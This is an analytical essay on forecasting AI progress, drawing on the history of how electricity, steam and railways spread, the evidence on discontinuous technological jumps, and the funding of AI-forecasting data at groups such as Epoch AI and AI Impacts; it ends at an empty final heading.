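AI Impacts argues that most technologies improve gradually, even most of those that people nominated as examples of jumps, so AI probably will too unless something makes it different. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments that AI is different and finds them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks as well as people.) A summary on AI Impacts' *Locality of AI Transition* page calls the rate of jumps across all technologies "extremely low".

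That wording is too strong for the finished study. The review mentions only about five verified examples. In 2017 Grace thought nuclear weapons were the only jump of much more than a century of progress. By 2020 she had found ten events and wrote that large jumps were more common than she used to believe, "though still not that common".

Progress in AI has mostly been gradual. Grace's 2013 report found fairly steady gains from better algorithms in several fields. In the later study, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 showed no jump equal to ten years of progress on the previous trend. The 2012 ImageNet result from Hinton's team didn't count as one either, although the contest had only two earlier years of results from which to estimate a trend.

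However, a ten-year jump is almost impossible in a field that moves as fast as AI. METR's time horizon, for example, has been doubling about every 129 days. If it went overnight from one hour to a month of full-time work, or about 170 hours, nearly everyone would be shocked, but the jump would equal only seven or eight doublings, or 2.6 years of progress. AI Impacts' method wouldn't count it as even a moderate jump. Similarly, a comment on Sempere's post points out that a secret trillion-dollar project in 2020 would have cost ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects of the day, yet would have been less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power. The rarity of century-long jumps is therefore little reassurance about jumps that could matter in AI.

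A more basic objection is that a smooth metric can hide an abrupt change in what a technology is good for. Another commenter on the same post complained that anyone who searches enough archives can find some measure on which progress was continuous. Large ships may have developed gradually in Europe, but to the Aztecs they appeared suddenly. Others in the discussion debated GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It probably continued the existing trend in predicting text, but one of them noted that this wouldn't rule out a jump in reasoning or in writing code.

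An example shows how this could happen. Suppose a job has 50 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. An AI system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. If errors fall tenfold every few years, the error rate follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but an employer sees a useless system become one that usually finishes the job.

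Grace accepts a version of this. She told Filan that she expects jumps when a technology has been improving for one purpose and somebody suddenly applies it to another. If programmers had spent decades on chess and then wrote the first program for "shmess", a slightly different game, computers would go from not playing shmess at all to playing it very well almost at once. She thinks something like this may explain why humans so abruptly outdid other apes at things like building, since evolution had been improving related abilities for other reasons.

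The objection weakens the argument for gradual AI but doesn't show that AI will jump. With enough metrics to choose from, someone can always find one that jumped and one that didn't. The objection is strongest when people name the important use in advance, and the performance it requires. The Atlantic flight required a range of about 1,600 miles, and anyone could have plotted how quickly aircraft were approaching it. It is much harder to say how reliable an AI system must be before a company will trust it with a whole job.

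## How do the effects of a new technology spread?

The effects of a new technology usually take decades to spread, even when the technology works well from the start. Electricity did not greatly raise productivity in American factories until almost forty years after the first commercial power station opened, and countries have adopted major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies have spread faster. The size of the effects is much less certain. Estimates of how much smaller the US economy would have been in 1890 without railways range from under 5% to 25%.

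Performance records, including those with sudden jumps, show only when a machine became able to do something. People then have to buy the machine, learn to use it and change other things to suit it.

### What a record would contain

A dataset of ripple effects would list, for each technology, the date of first working use, adoption by year and country, the inventions and industries that followed, the effects on work and political power, the delays between these steps, and any predictions people made beforehand. Nobody seems to have published one. Economists have collected adoption figures for many technologies, but most of the other information is in studies of single cases.

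Electricity is a good example because it is one of the best-documented technologies. The U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census* gives the date of the first power station and the numbers of electricians. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), by the economic historian Paul David, gives early figures for factories, and David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003) gives later ones. *The System Builders*, a set of lecture slides, covers homes before 1940. Ristuccia and Solomou's *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* compares factories in five countries, and Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo's *More Power to the People* (2021) studies the effects on Swedish workers.

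| Field | Entry for electricity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Electric power from central stations, for lighting and motors | – |
| First working use | 4 September 1882, at Pearl Street Station in New York, which had 59 customers after a month | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Share of power in US factories | Under 0.5% around 1890, 5% in 1899, 11% in 1904, just over 50% in 1919, nearly 80% in 1929 | David; David and Wright |
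| Share of US homes | 8% in 1907, 16% in 1912, 35% in 1920, 79% in 1940 | *The System Builders*; U.S. Census Bureau |
| Adoption abroad | Stations in Milan, Amsterdam, Brussels and St Petersburg by the end of 1883. Factories in Britain, France, Germany and Japan about 15 years behind American ones in the 1920s and 1930s | U.S. Census Bureau; Ristuccia and Solomou |
| Later inventions | Separate motors for each machine, battery-powered fork-lifts, electrical controls for chemical plants, household appliances | David and Wright; *The System Builders* |
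| New occupations | About 1,200 US electricians in 1880, 50,717 in 1900 and 212,964 in 1920 | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Effects on work | In Sweden, more jobs for workers with low to medium skills, and a shift out of farming | Molinder and colleagues |
| Effects on power | More strikes in Sweden, mostly for better pay and conditions. In the US, a shift in control of utilities from towns to states | Molinder and colleagues; David and Wright |
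| Main delay | Almost 40 years from the first station to the surge in factory productivity | David and Wright |
| Predictions | Some people expected electricity for everyone by 1901, but there seems to be no representative sample of forecasts | – |

Electric power has several possible starting dates. Thomas Edison built small power stations at his laboratory in 1879 and on a steamship in 1880, and David dates the first central stations to 1881. Visualizing Energy's *United States electricity history in four charts* says the modern American electric industry began in 1896, when a 37-megawatt hydroelectric plant opened at Niagara. Counting from 1896 instead of 1879 would shorten every delay in the entry by 17 years.

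A single adoption figure for each country would also be misleading. American factories were far ahead of European ones in electrification, but in 1935 only about 11% of American farms had power from a central station, compared with about 90% of German farms.

The predictions would be the hardest part to fill in properly. Émile Zola's novel *Travail* (1901) looks forward to a day when electricity "will be for everyone", and in rich countries that day came within about fifty years. But people remember only the good predictions, so a researcher would need to check every forecast from some fixed source, such as one engineering journal's issues for 1890. David thinks enthusiasts tend to have "technological presbyopia" (long-sightedness), meaning that they see the distant future clearly but miss the obstacles just ahead.

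### Why factories took so long

For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster. David and Wright attribute much of this surge to electricity, which by then had been on sale for nearly forty years.

In a factory that ran on steam or water, one engine turned long shafts near the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners first used electricity to turn sections of the same shafts, with one motor for each group of machines. That saved some energy but left the factory much as it was. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, usually on a single floor, so materials moved through faster. The buildings could be lighter because they no longer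 had to support the shafts, and workers could alter one department without shutting down the rest.

Factory owners had sensible reasons to wait, since their old plants still worked and replacing them early would have lost money. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914, once large regional companies had built bigger power stations and freed themselves from regulation by individual towns. Investment conditions in the 1920s then made it attractive to build completely new factories.

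Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. David and Wright think the surge came from electrification together with changes in the labor market, which also affected all the groups. More than a million Europeans had been arriving each year before 1914, until war and then new laws stopped them. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

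Other countries don't fit the American pattern very well. In Britain and Japan, factory productivity growth increased, but the increase was spread over the whole period between the wars. In France it rose in the 1920s and then stagnated, and in Germany Ristuccia and Solomou found no statistically significant change. Across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, they found a correlation of only 0.22 between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in output per worker, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

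The British test isn't very convincing, because it covers only five years in the middle of a depression, and the gains supposedly take decades. The international comparison is harder to dismiss, because British productivity accelerated when British factories still used roughly a third as much electricity per worker as American ones. The forty-year delay may therefore depend a lot on American circumstances.

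David had earlier used the dynamo, or electric generator, to explain a puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In *Computer and Dynamo*, David suggested that computers were at an early stage of the same kind of transition. According to his later paper, computers' share of the services that US businesses got from their equipment grew 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. The share of factory power from the motors that drove individual machines and tools had grown at nearly the same rate, 26.2% a year, from 1899 to 1914.

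The match is less impressive than it looks because David extrapolated the 1997 figure from data that ended in 1992. The computer series is also adjusted for quality improvements, while the motor series only counts horsepower. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) also finds that the two periods were similar, but that electricity was more widely adopted and the productivity slowdown was worse in the computer era.

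### General-purpose technologies

In *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed the best-known theory of why some technologies have such wide effects. A general-purpose technology has many uses, keeps improving, and gives industries that adopt it more reason to invent things of their own. For example, a better motor makes it worthwhile to redesign factories, and the redesigned factories increase demand for better motors.

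This can also delay progress. Suppose a company can develop a better motor for $10 million. It will earn $5 million from the motor if factories keep their old layouts and $20 million if they rebuild. Rebuilding costs the factories $30 million and saves them $20 million with the old motor or $50 million with the new one. If both sides invest, the motor company makes $10 million and the factories make $20 million. But either side would lose money by investing alone, so both may wait for years.

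The theory explains why a technology might stall and then spread quickly, but it doesn't predict when. Only some later versions predict that productivity will slow down at first. About the only prediction they share is that productivity will eventually surge, which is hard to disprove if the surge can come at any time.

Economists also disagree about which technologies qualify. Ristuccia and Solomou cite Alexander Field's review of eleven published lists, where only steam, electricity and computing appeared on every list. Other candidates include lasers, the factory system and chemical engineering. David and Wright worry that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

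Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, thought it premature to call AI a general-purpose technology, partly because most AI systems of the time were tied to a single task, a reason that is much weaker today. They also argued that AI is more like a power grid or a telephone network than a single invention, since it depends on data, chips, algorithms and many different companies. This view is still plausible, and if it is right, AI's adoption is harder to measure, because counting users leaves out most of the system.

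### Steam and the arithmetic of small shares

Growth accounting is a way to estimate how much a technology adds to economic growth. In its simplest form, it multiplies the growth of an input by that input's share of national income. For example, David reports Daniel Sichel's estimates for the United States from 1987 to 1993:

- Computer hardware: 17% growth × 0.9% of income ≈ 0.15 percentage points a year
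- Software: 15% growth × 0.7% of income ≈ 0.11 percentage points a year

Together they added about 0.26 points. New technologies contribute little at first, however fast they grow, because they make up a small part of the economy. The method assumes that all the benefit goes to the businesses that buy computers, so it leaves out any gains to other people.

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), Nicholas Crafts used growth accounting and found that steam added no more than about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of Britain's output per worker before 1830. Its contribution peaked at around 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, about a century after James Watt improved the steam engine and well over a century after Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places. Even in 1870, coal mining, cotton and metal manufacturing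 used two-thirds of all steam power, according to figures from Crafts and Terence Mills quoted by Ristuccia and Solomou.

Ristuccia and Solomou conclude that steam spread too gradually to cause the sudden changes in growth that the theory of general-purpose technologies predicts. Steam could still have transformed Britain over 150 years. A forecaster who assumed that such an important technology must quickly affect economic statistics would have dismissed steam for several generations.

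### America without railways

To measure what a technology did, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. In the most famous attempt, *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel estimated what it would have cost in 1890 to carry the same farm goods by canal, river and wagon, and subtracted the cost of carrying them by rail. The difference, which he called the social saving, was about 2.7% of national output. Including other freight would still have left it below 5%. This was surprisingly small, because many historians had thought railways were indispensable.

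Fogel's method overstates the loss in one way, because without railways farmers would have shipped less or moved closer to water. But it also leaves out whatever cheap transport made possible, such as larger factories, and this omission may understate the loss.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, returned to the question with a database of the transport network. They couldn't simply compare counties that had a railway with those that didn't, since a new line also affects places far away by changing where people buy and sell. Instead, they calculated each county's "market access", which is approximately

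market access of county *i* = sum over all other counties *j* of (population of *j*) × *τ*_*ij*^(−*θ*)

Here *τ* is the delivered price of goods divided by their original price, so 1.2 means transport adds 20%. The exponent *θ* measures how strongly trade responds to cost. If *θ* is 8, a railway that cuts the cost of reaching a market from 20% of the original price to 8% makes that market count 2.3 times as much.

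Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated how much farmland gained in value when its market access improved. They then calculated the effect of removing all the railways from the 1890 network. Farmland would have lost 60% of its value, equivalent to about 3.2% of national output each year. Their method was very different from Fogel's, but their estimate for agriculture was only slightly higher.

Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later included manufacturing and got a far larger estimate. They found that US output would have been 25% lower in 1890 without railways, according to ITIF (2020), a technology policy institute. Doubling a county's market access raised its manufacturing productivity by 43.2% between 1860 and 1880. They argue that many counties had been using too little labour, capital and material, so when railways led manufacturers there to expand, the extra production was worth much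 more than it cost. Fogel's calculation doesn't include such gains.

If the economy was growing by 4% a year, a loss of 3% would set it back by less than a year, and a loss of 25% by more than seven years. Economists still disagree by this much about the effect of railways on a single country in a single year, even though railways are among the most carefully studied technologies in history. A dataset of ripple effects should therefore give a range for each effect and state which alternative to the technology the researcher assumed.

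### How quickly countries adopt

Adoption is easier to measure, and the data cover many more cases. The CHAT dataset, which Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn helped to assemble, has figures for 104 technologies in 166 countries over about 200 years. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. A 2008 draft by Comin and Hobijn put the average at 47 years.

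Work of this kind treats every country's adoption curve for a technology as roughly the same curve, shifted sideways by the delay before the country starts using the technology and vertically by how intensively the country uses it afterwards. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that over two centuries poor countries caught up with rich ones in when they adopted technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. The date a technology arrives in a country can therefore be a poor guide to its effects there.

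Newer technologies have spread faster. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Emilie Rovito report that the gap between countries in their use of a typical technology has shrunk by 4% a year, which halves it in about 17 years. For technologies developed since 1925, the gap has closed three times as fast as for older ones. They also find that the same countries tend to lead in one technology after another.

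The 45-year average isn't a forecast for AI. It covers 166 countries, many of them poor for most of the period, and it measures the time until adoption, which may come long before any effect on the economy. It also starts from the date of invention, which for AI could be the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, Hinton's image recognition result of 2012 or the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Adding 45 years gives 2001, 2057 or 2067.

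### Where to stop counting

Electricity made refrigerators possible, and refrigerators changed how people shop. Electricity also made computers possible, and through them AI. A researcher who counted every indirect effect would attribute most of the modern economy to electricity. A usable dataset would need a fixed limit, such as effects within 50 years and no more than two steps away from the original technology. Any limit will be somewhat arbitrary, but using the same one for every technology would at least allow comparisons.

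Gains can also be counted twice when inventions depend on each other. Suppose motors and assembly lines together raise a factory's output by 50%, and neither helps without the other. Removing either one would lose the whole gain, so a study of motors and a study of assembly lines would each report 50%, and adding their results would give 100%. David and Wright avoid this by treating the assembly line as a "tributary" of electrification, but someone writing a history of the assembly line could just as well treat electrification as the tributary.

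Studies of ripple effects also concentrate on famous successes. The usual lists of important technologies leave out dedicated word processors, for example. These were one of the largest markets for single-task computers in the 1970s, but personal computers displaced them in the mid-1980s. A forecaster who averages data on steam, electricity and computers learns how technologies that important spread. To learn what happens to promising new technologies in general, she would need a sample chosen without knowing the outcomes, such as one drawn from the exhibits at an old industrial fair.

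The best evidence about causes tends to come from small, local comparisons. The Swedish state built two large hydroelectric plants, at Olidan and Älvkarleby, choosing the sites mainly for their waterfalls and their place in a planned national network. It then connected the plants with a power line, and some parishes got electricity early simply because they lay between them. Molinder and colleagues compared these parishes with the rest of the country, using data on strikes in 2,470 parishes.

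Strikes increased after electricity arrived. Workers mostly demanded higher wages or shorter hours, unlike those who attacked machines in early nineteenth-century England. They struck most in sectors where employers needed more workers, so electricity had apparently strengthened their bargaining position. But one study found that electrification reduced demand for semi-skilled workers in the United States, while in Sweden it created jobs for them.

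Comparisons like this can't easily show the effect on a whole country. If a factory moves from an unconnected parish to a connected one, the difference between the parishes grows by two factories' worth of jobs, but the country has gained none.

### Will AI spread faster?

In *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023), AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel concludes from this history that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, and that these changes usually happen gradually and at different times in different places. But he adds that AI could be more revolutionary if it ends up replacing human labour in most areas. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) presents the same two possibilities, and warns that present laws and methods of government could quickly become obsolete if AI breaks with the past.

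Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the main case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, getting people to use them and reorganising institutions around them. Different things limit the speed of each step, so fast progress in AI models needn't produce fast change elsewhere. Hospitals and other organisations that face serious risks need evidence that a system is safe, and much of that evidence comes only from careful use in the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor use the electrification of factories as an example of slow change. They also point out that someone who has tried a chatbot may use it for only a tiny part of their work.

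The opposing argument is that no earlier technology could do research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI's potential research effort grows 25-fold. This is because the same computers can run about ten times as many equally capable AI systems each year, and the stock of computers for running them grows 2.5-fold. If AI did as much research as all human researchers one year, it would do about 25 times as much as them the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this growth to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

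The tenfold figure is probably too high, because it is based on falling prices, which partly reflect cheaper hardware. With the roughly threefold gain that *The Price of Progress* found after removing the effect of hardware, AI research effort would still grow 7.5-fold a year. That is so much faster than 4% that the argument depends far less on the exact figure than on whether AI can do the whole job of a researcher and how much progress extra research effort would bring.

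Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects partly because institutions are slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that human decisions and official procedures would not keep up with technology, but they see this as a reason to start preparing now. They compare the situation to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also expect research that needs slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less than mathematics or computer science.

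Electricity spread slowly through factories partly because owners waited for old buildings and machines to wear out, and for utilities to bring cheap power to their area. AI companies, by contrast, can mostly reach customers over the internet, and an office can start using AI without altering its building. But factory owners also took years to work out how to organise production around small motors, and AI companies' customers have a similar problem. AI could help to solve it, since finding better ways to organise work is a kind of research. It is less clear how AI would speed up a safety trial, a change in the law or a manager's decision to trust AI.

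AI that could do a complete job might make some of the reorganisation unnecessary. Companies already know how to give work to freelancers, so they could give the same work to an AI system without changing how their offices are organised. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested this by giving AI agents real freelance projects. The best agent produced work at least as good as a professional's on 2.5% of them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. An employer would still need to know which projects were in that 41.3%, or pay someone to check them all.

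Effects on employment have been much smaller so far. Chatbots can do a lot of the work in call centres, for example. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that employment was 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. The fall coincided with the spread of chatbots, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused it.

In software, the gains from AI shrink between writing code and releasing it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, programmers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release than before. Downloads did not rise to match.

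Some of the extra code may have gone into better versions of existing products, or into private tools that nobody releases. But the result is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect if writing code was never the main obstacle. Companies also have to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it. The gap will probably close slowly if people keep doing those steps, as it did when factory owners learned to use motors, but it could close within a few years if AI agents take them over too. Repeating the study every year would help show which is happening.

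## Why does this research attract so little money, and does it deserve more?

Data on current AI now attract a fair amount of money. Epoch AI, which prioritizes tracking the leading models and companies, received about $27 million in large donations in the first ten months of 2026. Long records of AI research spending and of the ripple effects of earlier technologies still seem to have almost no dedicated funding. They probably deserve some, since one such dataset might cost between $240,000 and $1.6 million. But the case for funding them depends on whether anyone would act differently after seeing the figures.

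### Why few people volunteer to pay

Collecting historical data takes a lot of dull work. Finding out how much ten US agencies spent on AI in each of the last sixty years, for example, means collecting 600 figures. If each takes two hours to find, interpret and correct for inflation, the job takes 1,200 hours, or most of a working year, and covers only one country's public funding. The two hours are a guess, but past projects do seem to have run short of labour while they still had ideas to pursue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's notebook stopped after a year, and AI Impacts has around fifty suggested jumps in technology that it never finished examining.

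A common explanation is that academics get little credit for this work. A young economist gains more from a new theory than from a clean table of old budgets. This is probably right on average, but there are prominent exceptions. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* describes how the organisation began by curating data on AI models. That work led to its most cited paper, on trends in training compute. Data can also attract a large audience. The team behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake people, reported about a million website visitors in a funding appeal on Manifund. Epoch AI's site had 987,000 active users in 2025. People seem to get much more credit for publishing a striking chart than for keeping the data behind it up to date.

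Public data also have a free-rider problem. Suppose a dataset costs $300,000 and would be worth $20,000 to each of fifty organisations. It is worth $1 million in total, but none of the fifty would buy it alone, and each would rather wait for the others to pay.

Epoch AI has partly escaped this problem by selling its expertise. According to its *2025 impact report* (2026), it did 13 commissioned research projects and consultations that year. Its *Funders* page names Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the EU's AI Office and the investment firm Bridgewater among its clients. But clients want to know about current issues, such as how much electricity AI training will need, and none of the listed projects is a history of research spending.

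Selling research can also create conflicts of interest. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Epoch AI now discloses its clients and funders, and says it cares about full editorial independence in what it publishes. It also holds some AI and semiconductor stocks.

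The last part of the case is that historical data are of little use until someone combines many pieces. Researchers can't work out the returns to research effort from a spending series without a progress series for the same years. Muehlhauser, who went on to run AI governance grants at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), came to think that one-off papers of under a hundred pages usually add little to strategic understanding. He learned more from unusually thorough efforts, which often took one to five years of full-time work. One example he gives is Saif Khan's series on the computer chip supply chain. After five papers, Muehlhauser still couldn't tell whether the series was making progress, but he could after about eight, two years into the work.

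A critic replied that research normally works this way, with many people each adding a small piece. Muehlhauser thought this approach almost never succeeds in AI strategy when the pieces come from different authors, because much of the context stays in the first author's head.

The record mostly supports Muehlhauser, even though data should be an exception because other researchers can extend a table more easily than an argument. Different people collected the surviving figures on AI spending for different purposes, and the figures don't form a single series.

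His estimate of one to five years of work implies a rough cost of $240,000 to $1.6 million, based on spending per full-time worker at two organizations. Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025 with 21 full-time staff, or about $240,000 each. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* gives a 2026 budget of $4.1 million for the equivalent of about 13 full-time staff, or roughly $320,000 each.

### What funders have paid

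*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) has the best early figures. It adds up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce the risk that AI far more capable than people will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The strategy row below is reconstructed from the paper's descriptions.

| $ million | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI safety | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 10.5 |
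| AI strategy, roughly | 0.9 | 0.9–1.6 | 1.1–2.0 | 1.3–2.4 |

In 2014 about half the money went to strategy at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and half to technical work at MIRI. Most of the growth in 2015 came from MIRI and from companies, so at most half of that growth can have gone to strategy. Strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016. The 2017 range is based on a guess that they grew by another 20%.

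Whatever the exact level, strategy's share of the money fell by about 40% in 2016, because total spending doubled while spending on strategy grew by a fifth. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* suggests that funders found it harder to define and improve a career path into non-technical work. Pay also explains part of the gap. Several researchers moved from nonprofits to DeepMind and OpenAI, where the estimate assumes each researcher costs $300,000, so spending on technical work rose faster than the amount of work done.

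Collecting data was only a small part of strategy research. AI Impacts, which collected more than most, had very little funding. The EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)* page lists just over $700,000 from the organisation's three main funders between its founding in 2014 and July 2022, though this apparently leaves out a $364,893 grant from Open Philanthropy in June 2022.

AI Impacts then grew from two to seven full-time staff in 2022, choosing from more than 250 applicants, Stewart and Grace (2022) report. In December it had about $662,000, enough for five to eight months, and needed another $395,000 to $895,000 to get through 2023. It had also expected the FTX Future Fund to pay for its survey of AI researchers, but the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund collapsed first.

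AI Impacts received more money in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave it $620,000 in general support and $345,000 for another survey of what researchers expect, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* (2023) page records a further $162,000. None of these grants was specifically for historical data. AI Impacts still shrank, and in October 2025 its website listed three researchers and one support contractor, with three of the people it had hired in 2022 listed as past contributors.

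| Organisation | Period | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | End of 2022 | 7 | $0.66m in hand |
| AI Impacts | October 2025 | 3 researchers, 1 contractor | – |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | 13 people, equal to 9 full-time | $1.96m grant |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 21 full-time | $10.3m raised, $5m spent |
| Epoch AI | January–October 2026 | – | $26.7m in listed donations |

Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* set a fundraising target of $6.07 million over two years, and Epoch AI has since raised far more. The largest grant it has received, $22.7 million in October 2026, may have to last several years. That grant came from Coefficient Giving, which has given about 96% of all the money in Epoch AI's published list of large donations. If Coefficient Giving stopped giving, Epoch AI, the best-known source of data on AI progress, would have to shrink or find many new clients.

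### Which data still lack funding?

Research on rates of AI progress is underfunded only where it concerns past progress. Epoch AI and METR follow the strongest models closely, and companies pay for some of the testing. But few people are extending Grace's data series on older subfields or rerunning old programs on new machines. Epoch AI planned to work less intensively on non-frontier AI in 2026, which makes sense for its audience but leaves no one obviously responsible for those series.

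Spending data have the same gap, because company accounts are useful only for the last few years. Interns at AI Impacts worked on AI research funding in the summer of 2022, but they also covered half a dozen other topics, so it received far less work than a year of archival research would involve.

The case for funding research on ripple effects is more complicated, because economic historians already study them with ordinary academic money. AI funders don't need to pay for another good paper on railways. But hundreds of such papers still need to be put into one format, with the same limits on what counts as an effect, and academic departments have little reason to do that.

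Low budgets don't prove that a subject deserves more money. Muehlhauser wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find AI governance work good enough to fund. He blamed a shortage of people who shared its aims, uncertainty about which goals were worth pursuing, and the difficulty of defining projects for people who didn't share those aims.

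Collecting historical data should have been an easy way around that last difficulty, because a historian can count DARPA grants without having any view on the far future. Either nobody made a good proposal or the funder didn't think the results were worth the price, and it is hard to know which. AI Impacts clearly had plenty of applicants, though, so a general shortage of willing people isn't the whole explanation.

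### From data to forecasts and laws

The clearest example of historical data shaping a forecast is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines, written for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that could transform the economy, using biological reference points that included the computing power of the human brain, the computation a person does in a lifetime, and the computation in all of natural selection. She then projected when someone could afford that much computation.

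The second step relies on trends. *AI safety forecasting questions* lists 14 of the model's inputs as open questions, including the cost of the largest training run, how fast that cost doubles and how fast the price of computing halves.

An invented example shows how much one trend can matter. Suppose the training run would need a thousand times more computing than anyone can now afford, which is about ten doublings. Spending doubles every two years, the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and better algorithms halve the requirement every three years. Together these trends add up to 1.23 doublings a year, so the run becomes affordable in about eight years. If new data show that algorithms instead halve the requirement every eight months, the total rises to 2.4 doublings a year and the wait falls to just over four years.

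Cotra's forecast moved in the same way. In 2020, her median date was around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that she brought it forward to about 2040 two years later, after algorithms and computing had improved faster than she expected. They also report that putting newer trends into this kind of model gives dates around 2030.

But the model also depends on estimates of the brain's computing power, which differ by several orders of magnitude, and better trend data can't narrow that range. If the requirement in the example is a thousand times larger than assumed, the wait at the faster rate goes back up to about eight years, so the better data hasn't changed the estimated date.

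Laws use compute data more directly. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which gives its developer extra duties. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. The training compute of leading models has grown about fourfold a year, so the two thresholds are roughly 20 months of growth apart.

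It is difficult to show that any particular dataset led lawmakers to pick those numbers, but the data are useful for predicting a threshold's effects. Epoch AI gives the example of estimating how many developers a rule would affect, and pointing out that legislators would have to raise the threshold to keep that number small.

Data on algorithmic progress suggest that regulators would instead have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same abilities. If efficiency triples in a year, a model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU's threshold, can match one that needed 10^25 the year before. Data can't settle whether the law is meant to cover a few leading companies or every model above a certain level of ability, and the choice to raise or lower the threshold depends on that purpose.

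Epoch AI also asked people how they had used its work in 2025, and published some of the replies. Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving often took values from Epoch AI's reports for its new analysis of timelines, which informs its AI grants. Eli Lifland, of the group behind AI 2027, used the Epoch Capabilities Index to set the rate of software progress in a forecasting model. Rohin Shah said that Google DeepMind applies the index's method to its internal models. Philip Fox's team relied on Epoch AI's data on computing clusters for a report on Germany's computing strategy, and the report informed conversations with senior policymakers.

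These are presumably some of the most favourable replies. They show that people use the numbers in their work, but not how often the numbers changed a decision. Some of the users also help fund or run Epoch AI. Coefficient Giving pays most of its costs, and both Cotra and Tom Davidson, co-author of the case for a software explosion, sit on its board. In one way this solves the free-rider problem, because a funder that needs the figures badly enough will pay for them by itself. But it also gives one funder's questions a large influence over what gets measured.

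### What forecasters still lack

Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed forecasting methods for RAND in 2026, call the field's infrastructure immature. Forecasters have no settled predictions of advanced AI to learn from, few benchmarks that stay difficult, no continuous tracking of what the newest AI models can do, and little independent checking of influential forecasting models. They found no systematic attempt to reproduce Cotra's results.

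The review sets out five areas for investment: adversarial checks on forecasting models, tournaments on events six to 24 months away, better measurement of capabilities, models of how AI spreads through the economy, and indicators that would warn of rapid gains. The models of AI's spread are close to the old request for data on ripple effects, and elsewhere the review calls for more historians of technology. The five areas do not include a long record of research spending.

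*AI safety forecasting questions*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned, is even less encouraging. It includes two questions, on how much a score on a programming benchmark would rise for each extra researcher and for each extra $100 million, and gives both its lowest rating for importance. The ratings may be low because the benchmark is so narrow, but the compilers may also have seen less value in measuring returns to research effort than writers on the subject usually claim.

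### Would better data change decisions?

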